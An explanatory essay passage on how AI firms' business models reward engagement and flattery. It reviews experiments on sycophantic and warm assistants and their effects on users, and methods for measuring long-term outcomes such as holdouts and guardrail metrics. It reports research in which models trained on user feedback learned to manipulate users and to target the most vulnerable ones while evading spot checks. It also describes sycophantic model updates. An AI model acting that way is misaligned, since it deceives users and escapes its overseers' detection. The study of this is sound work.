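How much a company gains from an extra visit depends on who pays for it. Subscribers pay the same amount however much they use the assistant, while every answer costs the company money to compute. Business customers often pay by usage, and advertisers pay to reach users who visit.

Suppose someone sends an assistant 100 messages a month and completes ten tasks with its help. Each message costs the company $0.02. A new version ends every answer with an invitation to keep chatting, so the person sends 110 messages a month but still completes ten tasks.

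| Source of revenue | Monthly profit before | Monthly profit after |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 | $18.00 | $17.80 |
| Ads worth $0.03 per message | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Fee of $0.05 per message | $3.00 | $3.30 |
| Fee of $0.50 per completed task | $3.00 | $2.80 |

Ads and fees per message make a chattier assistant more profitable, while subscriptions and fees per task make it less so. But a company that sells subscriptions also profits from anything that stops people from canceling. If invitations to keep talking make the assistant feel like a friend and lower churn from 5% to 4.8% a month, the expected profit from a subscriber rises from $360 to about $371, even after the cost of the extra computing. Such a company has little reason to lengthen conversations for their own sake, but it has a strong reason to keep an assistant that people are attached to, whether or not it is good for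 them.

OpenAI can end up chasing daily visits even without advertising. It loses money on a free user who never sees an ad, but it might eventually persuade that person to subscribe, so daily visits look valuable as an early sign of future subscriptions.

Usage fees come closest to paying for results, at least when customers check the work. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, advises businesses to add up the full cost of a type of work, including staff time and corrections, and divide it by the number of tasks that met their standard. For example, if a model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $1 of an employee's time, each success costs $1.10/0.5 = $2.20. A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time lowers this to $1.40/0.9, or about $1.56.

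Friar is selling the more expensive models, but the arithmetic is right, and a customer who does the calculation will not pay extra for flattery. As with Holmstrom and Milgrom's commercial buildings, the buyer can check the quality. This check works well for software that has to pass tests or a support request that somebody has to resolve, but much less well for advice on strategy, where the manager who pays for the assistant may enjoy hearing that the plan is excellent.

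Developers usually pay for the amount of text a model processes, so a wordy answer brings in more money than a short one. Competition limits how far a company can exploit this. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic's latest Opus model made tasks 40% cheaper for customers than its predecessor. Anthropic would earn as much as before only if customers ran about two-thirds more tasks. A company would be unlikely to accept lower revenue per task if it expected customers to keep paying for waste, but doing so makes sense if they can easily switch.

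### OpenAI's stated aims

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

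Return visits are a better measure than time spent. Bing made a similar choice when it picked sessions per user over queries. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people can get stuck in a session but decide deliberately whether to start one. That argument for return visits would no longer hold if people opened the assistant on impulse, or because nobody else always agreed with them. A very good answer can also reduce visits, since someone who learns how to fix a spreadsheet formula won't need to ask again next week.

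By the employees' account, HH did well on return visits, so neither a promise not to maximize time spent nor a rule that counted return visits as proof of usefulness would have kept it from users. In the same post, OpenAI also said it was improving how it measured long-term, real-world usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment, which is closer to what the HH launch lacked.

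### Ads in ChatGPT

In 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for US adults using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the decision as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing.

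OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the company's principles for these ads. Under these principles, the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a clear label. OpenAI doesn't sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and it offers a paid version without ads. It doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. During the test, it would also keep ads away from topics such as health and politics, and from anyone it believed to be under 18.

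The rule about answers addresses the most obvious danger, that an assistant might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid. But each conversation is still a chance to show an ad, so a model that brings people back more often earns more, even if no advertiser influences its answers. OpenAI could follow all of these principles and still launch a more flattering model because it increased return visits.

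ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI claimed an annualized $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*, and announced $1 billion on August 31 in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then ads had reached more than 40 countries, and in most campaigns advertisers paid per click or let the software aim for results such as purchases. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December Friar put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike. An annualized figure scales a short period's revenue up to a full year, so the $3 billion could easily prove too high.

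Ads bring in $2 billion a year, about 4% of OpenAI's revenue and less than $2 for each of its more than one billion weekly users. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading someone to subscribe than by showing them a few more ads, and the ad business is too small to explain much of how it trains its models. That could change if ad revenue keeps growing while other revenue stays flat.

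OpenAI also says that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong as ads spread, but it published no figures. Even good figures would not yet show the long-run effect. On Pandora, the effect of ads on listening took more than a year to level off, and ChatGPT has carried ads for only about ten months. The long-run effect may be much smaller on ChatGPT, because ads below an answer are less intrusive than ads that interrupt music.

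### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement less than three weeks later by promising to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separate ads would create an incentive to keep people using Claude longer and returning more often, and that neither necessarily shows that Claude was helpful. It adds that the most useful conversation might be a short one. OpenAI, by contrast, treats a return visit as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

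Staying ad-free costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business customers, and Rijo reports that 11,900 of its customers spend more than $100,000. Anthropic also has fewer free users to pay for. But it still has a reason to want people to return, because subscribers who stop using Claude will eventually cancel. Having no ads removes one incentive to chase visits, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ignores ratings or retention when it chooses between models.

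Anthropic also predicts that advertising incentives tend to grow once a company's revenue targets include advertising. In January, OpenAI planned to choose ads based on the current conversation and place them below the answer. By August, it could also base them on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, where their country and settings allowed, and was exploring more "native" ways for businesses to interact with people. This expansion supports the prediction about ads themselves, but it isn't evidence that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI still says they don't.

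Google has sold search ads for decades, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026) reported in January that Google and Microsoft were already earning billions from AI-powered ad placements. Google has put ads in its AI-generated search answers, but Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said the same month that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant. His statement covered only current plans, so it is weaker than Anthropic's promise. Google can also keep an assistant free of ads more easily while search brings in revenue.

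Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A conversation can therefore earn Meta money without containing an ad, because someone who asks about hiking boots may later see an ad for them in the feed. A rule that only keeps ads out of the chat window would not remove that financial incentive.

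## What assistant users' immediate approval leaves out

People usually rate an assistant's answer before they have acted on it. If an assistant praises a weak business plan, the user can give the answer a thumbs-up and lose their savings a year later, but the rating stays in the company's data as a success. In several recent experiments, researchers measured both what people thought of an assistant and outcomes that a rating misses, such as whether they wanted to apologize after an argument or how they felt weeks later.

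### Taking the user's side in an argument

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or the opposite.

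The table shows how people's answers differed after an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

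The other experiment with imagined disputes gave similar results. Some of its participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it changed both groups' views of the dispute by about the same amount. Participants often described the approving assistant as "objective" or "fair", so they thought they were getting good advice and weren't knowingly choosing flattery over honesty.

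The experiment with real disputes is closer to everyday use, but nobody established who was at fault. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and for them it was reasonable not to apologize. The researchers also compared approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They measured intentions right after the chat, not whether anyone's friendship suffered.

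Later experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that criticism mattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the harm from a single flattering chat may be smaller than their figures suggest.

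Higher quality ratings and a 13% stronger intention to return are good results for a company. An A/B test would count both in favor of the approving version, but it wouldn't record that a user never apologized to their sister.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group used none of these versions. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

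People who used the sycophantic version felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. But although they spent just as much time with other people, they were less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

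The difference is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They found no difference in participants' general mood or openness to being wrong. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade.

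In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions briefly without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose an assistant's personality, as OpenAI now does, therefore won't necessarily protect them from flattery. But nearly half preferred a version that didn't flatter them, and a company that picked one default by majority vote would ignore that preference.

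None of this obviously hurts the company. Someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying might use the assistant more.

### Liking an assistant less but wanting it more

Approval can also change with experience. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

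After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The gap was closing by about 0.36 points per conversation and would have disappeared after roughly six weeks at that rate, though the trend might not have continued. A company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

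Participants didn't find the warm versions any more helpful, even at the start, so a company could have avoided this mistake by asking users whether a conversation was helpful instead of engaging. That wouldn't work for sycophancy, because people in the three-week trial thought the sycophantic assistant was more helpful too.

While the appeal of the warm versions faded, people became more attached to them. When conversations ended, they were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than users of the cold versions, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached to the assistant while liking it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used the warm versions. After four weeks, the warm versions had neither improved nor worsened people's emotional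 health or social lives compared with the cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people will like this behavior less over time than the short-term preferences used in training suggest. This is a bigger problem for a company that judges its models by ratings than for one that judges them by return visits, since people may come back to something they are attached to even if they enjoy it less.

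Users preferred a moderately warm version to the warmest one, so optimizing for their approval would limit how warm the assistant became. But the moderately warm version also produced the most attachment, so that limit wouldn't protect people from becoming dependent.

### Following advice without feeling better

Ordinary advice, like flattery and warmth, can win people's confidence without doing them much good. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. When the researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later, about 95% responded.

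About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. More than 60% said they had done so even when the advice was high-stakes. *Tailored to you* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may follow advice and also feel better for reasons unrelated to it.

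Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also covered only one conversation and relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Even so, Luettgau and colleagues found that people's stated intention to follow the advice predicted well whether they did. Following the advice wouldn't show that the user was better off, but a company could easily treat it as proof of usefulness because the user liked the advice enough to act on it.

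A company probably loses very few customers by giving advice with no lasting benefit, because people can't see how their lives would have gone without it. Advice that turns out badly is a bigger risk, particularly if people follow it when the stakes are high. In this trial, a filter removed potentially harmful messages. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one.

### Getting the answer without learning the method

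Solving a problem for someone clearly helps them at the time, but it may affect how well they can solve the next one alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the main experiment on fractions, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems, then lost access without warning for three more. The control group did all 14 unaided.

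People who used GPT-5 solved more problems while they had it, but afterward they solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They also skipped more of them (10% against 7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger in a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people in the final analysis. The GPT-5 group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

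The first experiment, also on fractions, found a gap of 57% to 74%, but its design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying its answers.

The results of the main fractions experiment depended on how people had used the assistant:

| Group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
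|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers (61% of those with GPT-5) | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use it (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these differences don't prove that copying answers caused the decline. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, which makes a causal link more plausible, but people who ask for answers may be less interested in learning.

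The control group had also practiced on 11 problems that many GPT-5 users had barely attempted. GPT-5 may therefore have replaced some useful practice more than it damaged anyone's abilities. Losing that practice hurts a student, but an accountant who never needs to work out fractions by hand may not care. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward, so we don't know whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over months of use.

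The experiments measured performance, not approval, but an assistant that gives correct answers on demand would presumably get good ratings. It might also keep its users longer, because people who haven't learned to do a task themselves still need help with it. An employer is more likely to object than the user, because the employer pays for the assistant and may later find that its junior staff can't check the assistant's work.

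### A month of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavier use in a four-week trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though many used it for less. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

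This random assignment most clearly affected how much time people spent. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. The extra time may not mean they enjoyed the voices more, since speaking and listening can take longer than typing and reading.

The paper also reports that voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. These differences were tiny, at most about a tenth of a point on scales of four or five points, and they appeared after the researchers adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT. That adjustment weakens the evidence because the type of voice affected how long people talked, so comparing only people with similar usage partly undoes the random assignment.

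The trial's most worrying result concerns daily use, which wasn't randomized. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Heavy use might have caused this, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably also become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

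Some of a company's most active users may be the people who are doing worst, yet its metrics make them look like its most satisfied customers. This is a problem whether their heavy use or their difficulties came first.

### What happens when companies train on approval

In most of these experiments, researchers made the assistant flattering or warm on purpose. Two older results concern what happens when developers optimize directly for users' reactions.

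In 2023, Chai, which makes companion chatbots, described tests on groups of 10,000 new users. The company selected responses that a model predicted would keep people talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. This was good evidence that a company can tune a chatbot to bring people back, but Chai didn't measure whether users benefited.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. Average ratings or spot checks could easily miss this selective manipulation. However, real people might not react like the simulated users.

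OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update soon provided a real example of ratings contributing to sycophancy, though not of a model picking out vulnerable people. In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues added evidence from everyday use in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude agreed that other people were persecuting the user or wrote a message to a partner that the user sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated conversations with the potential for distortion more favorably than usual.

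The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Those who had done something that didn't reflect their own values tended to give lower ratings than usual, perhaps because they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. So some users notice the harm and report it, but the people most badly misled may be the least likely to complain. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

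### The argument from "alignment myopia"

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that such results come from a general flaw in how developers align AI models, meaning how they train models to behave as people want. The researchers, who work at Google, call this flaw "alignment myopia". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers rely heavily on short-term signals, such as ratings and choices between two answers.
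2. This makes sense only if what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later.
3. It often isn't, because people's preferences conflict, change over time and lean toward immediate satisfaction.
4. People use assistants repeatedly, and this gradually changes how they think, feel and relate to others. A rating of one answer can't capture such changes.
5. Developers who train on these signals therefore risk making assistants that please people now and harm them later, and should take long-term well-being into account.

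OpenAI's description of its training supports the claim about short-term signals, although the company also scores answers for accuracy and safety. Those scores can limit flattery, so training on ratings doesn't necessarily produce a sycophantic model. Good evidence also supports the claim that preferences are a poor guide to later benefit. The warm assistants lost much of their appeal within a month, and people in the imagined disputes preferred replies that told them they were right when most outsiders thought they were wrong.

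The evidence is weakest on gradual, lasting change. The three-week trial found a small drop in social satisfaction, the four-week trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health, and one conversation about a personal problem had no lasting effect on well-being. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise eroded as they used AI. But they list many other dangers, such as weaker communities and a more volatile public mood, that studies lasting a few weeks can't confirm or rule out. They acknowledge that training is only one of several causes.

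Their conclusion is cautious enough to hold despite these gaps. A developer can see that ratings wouldn't be enough to detect whether assistants were making people lonelier, even without proof that they are. But the developer would need much better evidence before accepting lower ratings to gain one particular long-term benefit.

They also warn against optimizing for long-term retention, which can reward addictive use. Many social media companies turned to it after realizing that clicks were a poor guide, and an AI company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with daily visits could repeat that mistake.

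### Who decides what is good for users?

Someone waiting for the results of a medical test may want reassurance rather than a list of possible diagnoses, and may be right to want it. Researchers who treat this as a bias assume they know better than the user what the conversation is for. In the experiment where people chose between three assistants, those who picked the sycophantic one mostly valued being understood, which is a good reason to enjoy a conversation and doesn't show that anyone was fooled.

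Correcting users also risks paternalism, or overriding their choices for their own good. For example, an assistant that pushed everyone to apologize after an argument would harm someone with an abusive partner. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and point out that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures. They don't want developers to impose a single definition of welfare, but they don't explain how a company should decide when to overrule a user.

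When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for subscribers within days. Users protested again when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them said the model had helped them through illness or loneliness.

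The distress of users who lost GPT-4o doesn't settle whether it was good for them. Participants in the four-week trial also became attached to assistants that brought no measurable benefit. But some people may benefit a great deal even when the average shows no benefit, and nobody outside OpenAI can say that these users were wrong about their own lives. Taking away something people rely on can also harm them, even if it would have been better never to offer it.

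The objection is much stronger against refusing people what they ask for than against changing the default. Someone who tells an assistant to be encouraging has made a choice, but someone who asks whether a business plan will work has asked for an honest opinion, and flattery doesn't respect that request. A company also has to choose some default, and one trained on thumbs-up ratings isn't neutral, because it gives extra influence to people who press the button and to how they feel in the moment.

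### When harm to users costs the company

An AI company loses money from harming its users only if they notice and leave, they sue, or the harm damages its reputation or leads to regulation. In the earlier example of a $20 subscription, an assistant that felt like a friend lowered churn slightly and raised expected profit by about $11 per subscriber, or about $11 million across a million subscribers.

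Suppose the same assistant seriously harms one subscriber in 10,000, or 100 people. The company loses more than it gains only if each case costs it more than $110,000 on average. If 90 of the 100 never connect the harm to the assistant, the other ten would have to cost more than $1.1 million each. Lawsuits and bad publicity can easily cost that much in the worst cases, such as a suicide, but a damaged friendship or a skill someone never learned will probably cost the company nothing.

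Users can test code immediately, so competition should make assistants more honest about code than about personal matters, where flattery seems to do the most harm. Someone who has lost touch with a brother after an argument may never learn that a different answer from the assistant would have helped.

We don't know whether sycophancy makes people leave in the long run. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to use the assistant again, but didn't check whether they did. In the trials that lasted several weeks, participants used the assistant on a fixed schedule, so the researchers couldn't see who would have stopped. Chai measured retention, but people choose a companion app for different reasons than a general assistant. OpenAI has published no figures on how often users of its withdrawn GPT-4o update returned. A company might lose users after a few months if they tire of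 flattery as they tired of warmth, or keep them for years if they become attached.

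## Measuring later outcomes before and after a launch

An AI lab could find out whether flattery eventually drives people away by giving two random groups of users different models for six months and counting how many stay. Social networks and music services have run comparisons like this for years. They also use quicker checks, such as guardrail metrics and surveys. AI researchers have developed tests of a model's behavior that don't need users.

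### Holdouts

*Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from Statsig, which sells testing software, reports that most teams on Facebook's core app kept a holdout of 1–5% of users for six months at a time. This let them measure the combined effect of everything they had launched.

A holdout can also reveal benefits that a short test misses. When Facebook tried inviting viewers of its game streams to join the streamer's community, more people joined, but the business metrics hadn't moved after four weeks. The team launched the feature anyway with a small holdout, and four months later it found a double-digit increase in its main metrics.

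Spotify, the music-streaming service, uses a different design, keeping a group of users out of all of a quarter's experiments (Spotify, 2020). When the quarter ends, it gives some of them every change it decided to launch and compares them with the rest. This estimates the combined effect of the changes without the winner's curse. But those users have only just received the changes, so the comparison won't reveal a slow decline unless this final test is also long.

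Holdouts are expensive and can fail without anyone noticing. If the old version breaks, the new one will look better than it is. If one team forgets to exclude the holdout from a launch, the two groups become more alike, a risk Spotify lists when hundreds of teams are launching changes. Statsig advises teams to check a holdout about once a month, since a mistake can waste half a year.

A lab can avoid the problem of deleted cookies by testing only signed-in users. However, those users may differ from others, which is an example of the selection bias that Dmitriev and colleagues warn about in long experiments.

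### Detecting a 0.1-point change in retention

In the earlier subscription example, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in monthly churn was enough to cancel a 2% gain in revenue. To detect a change this small, a company needs roughly

users per group = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the share of users still active a month later and *d* is the change, here 0.001. The 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

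| Monthly retention | Users in each of two equal groups | Users in a holdout, compared with a far larger group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 million | 0.37 million |
| 80% | 2.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 50% | 3.9 million | 2.0 million |

If retention is 80%, a lab with 100 million monthly users would need to hold back about 1.3% of them to reliably detect the change. A lab with a million users couldn't do so even with half of them on each model, because the smallest change it could reliably detect would be about 0.22 percentage points.

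Running a small test for longer doesn't necessarily help. *SQR* (2018) gives the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. A two-day test on half of all users would detect the loss, while a two-week test on 10% of users would lose more revenue and still be too small to detect it. This is a good argument against using small tests to measure immediate effects, but a two-day test can't measure an effect that takes months to develop.

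### When the model keeps changing

Suppose a lab launches model A in January and model B in April, and keeps a holdout group on December's model until July. If users given the newer models stay at a higher rate, the lab won't know whether A or B caused the difference. It will also have retired A by then, so the result comes too late to change that decision.

The newer models are probably also more capable, which could hide harm from flattery. If people in the holdout left because a rival's assistant writes better code, A and B would seem better at retaining users even if their flattery was driving some away.

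Sigerson and colleagues list experiments on a changing product among the open problems in their field. They point out that a product can change even when nobody is working on it, because its algorithm keeps learning from new data.

A lab could avoid much of this problem by holding out part of the training recipe instead of a model. It would train two versions of each new model, identical except that only one learns from thumbs-up ratings. At each launch, the same random group of users would get the version trained without ratings, and everyone else would get the other. After six months, the difference in outcomes between the groups would show the effect of training on ratings, averaged over several models. That result would still be useful when the lab trains its next model.

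The lab would have to pay for extra training, run safety tests on both versions and keep both available. The result also might not apply to a future model that responds differently to ratings. No lab appears to have published such a test.

### Guardrail metrics

Teams can get a faster answer from guardrail metrics, such as retention or loading speed. But if a guardrail blocks a launch only when a metric drops by a statistically significant amount, a harmful change can pass because the test had too few users to detect the harm.

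Spotify reverses the burden of proof. For each guardrail, the team sets a margin, the largest drop it would accept, and the change passes only if the data rule out anything worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With the usual 95% confidence interval, the rule is

measured change − 1.96 × standard error > −margin.

Suppose 80% of users are normally still active after a month, and the margin is 0.3 percentage points. The table compares a harmful change, which lowers retention by 0.5 points, with a harmless one.

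| Users per group | Harmful change passes if there is no significant drop | Harmful change passes the margin rule | Harmless change passes the margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 76% | Under 1% | 11% |
| 200,000 | 2% | Under 0.1% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost never | Almost never | Over 99% |

Under the margin rule, a small test mostly hurts the team that runs it by blocking that team's harmless changes, so the team has a good reason to run a larger test.

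Each extra guardrail raises the number of users needed. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* considers independent guardrails that would each pass a harmless change 80% of the time. A harmless change would pass five such guardrails 33% of the time, and ten 11% of the time. Each of five guardrails would need to pass a harmless change about 96% of the time to restore the overall chance to 80%, which takes roughly 80% more users.

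A team can also make the rule ineffective by choosing a wide margin. If the margin is a full point, a change that clearly lowers retention by half a point in a large test would still pass. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore recommends also checking for a statistically significant drop of any size. Even then, several launches could each cause a loss too small to detect, so a team with guardrails still needs a holdout.

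Airbnb uses guardrails to protect teams from each other's launches. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that a launch needs further review if it lowers another team's metric by more than a set threshold or if the test is too imprecise. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any significant drop also triggers a review. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them. We can't tell whether the rest were harmless or the reviewers were too lenient.

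Airbnb's example of a precision requirement is fairly weak. It allows a standard error of up to 0.8 times the threshold, so a harmless change could appear to exceed the threshold by chance about 11% of the time. A change whose true harm equaled the threshold would appear to exceed it only half the time.

A guardrail also can't protect anything the company doesn't record. Suppose a new assistant doubles the rate of serious harm from 1 to 2 users in 10,000. If the lab knew about every case, about 235,000 users per group would be enough to detect the increase. A large lab has that many users, but it usually has no record of a ruined friendship or a bad investment, and the extra harm would barely affect retention.

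### Surveys in feeds

Companies can learn some of what their metrics miss by asking users. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held ranked content partly by predicted survey answers. At one of them, the predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

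The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the answers. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether the post would make other people angry. They also tend to give a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used mostly favorable options, ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question for the answers it will produce. Former Facebook employees claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

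In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) asked some users of a large social media platform, right after a video, how likely they were to return to view more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They also asked other users whether a video had been worth their time or matched their interests.

They then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model that used only people's behavior and background was right 78% of the time, and adding the answers about returning raised this to 83%. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

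This doesn't prove that better videos bring people back, because someone who already loves the app will say they are likely to return whatever they have just watched. The A/B test is better evidence. The researchers built a model to predict answers to the question, promoted videos it scored highly and demoted those it scored poorly. After 14 days, the results were as follows:

| Metric | Change | Margin of error |
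|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes (as a rate) | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Users probably got slightly better videos, since fewer users complained. The gain in sessions was tiny and only just statistically significant, and two weeks is too short to show a long-term effect. In the abstract of the published version, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) are more careful and claim only a link to "short-horizon retention". The question is also about whether people will come back, not whether they will be glad they did, so it serves the firm's interest more directly than the user's.

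Pinterest looks for early behavior that predicts whether people will return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. They looked for what distinguished the roughly 4% who became active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks.

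Browsing many topics superficially seemed to be a good sign, but it became a bad one when the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs. Pinterest's ranking now rewards these two behaviors and treats opening an image and leaving within a second as a bad sign. Wang and colleagues report that this improved retention in A/B tests. Like the survey question, however, retention measures whether people come back, and some people are unhappy after following a long chain of related images, which the researchers call a "rabbit hole".

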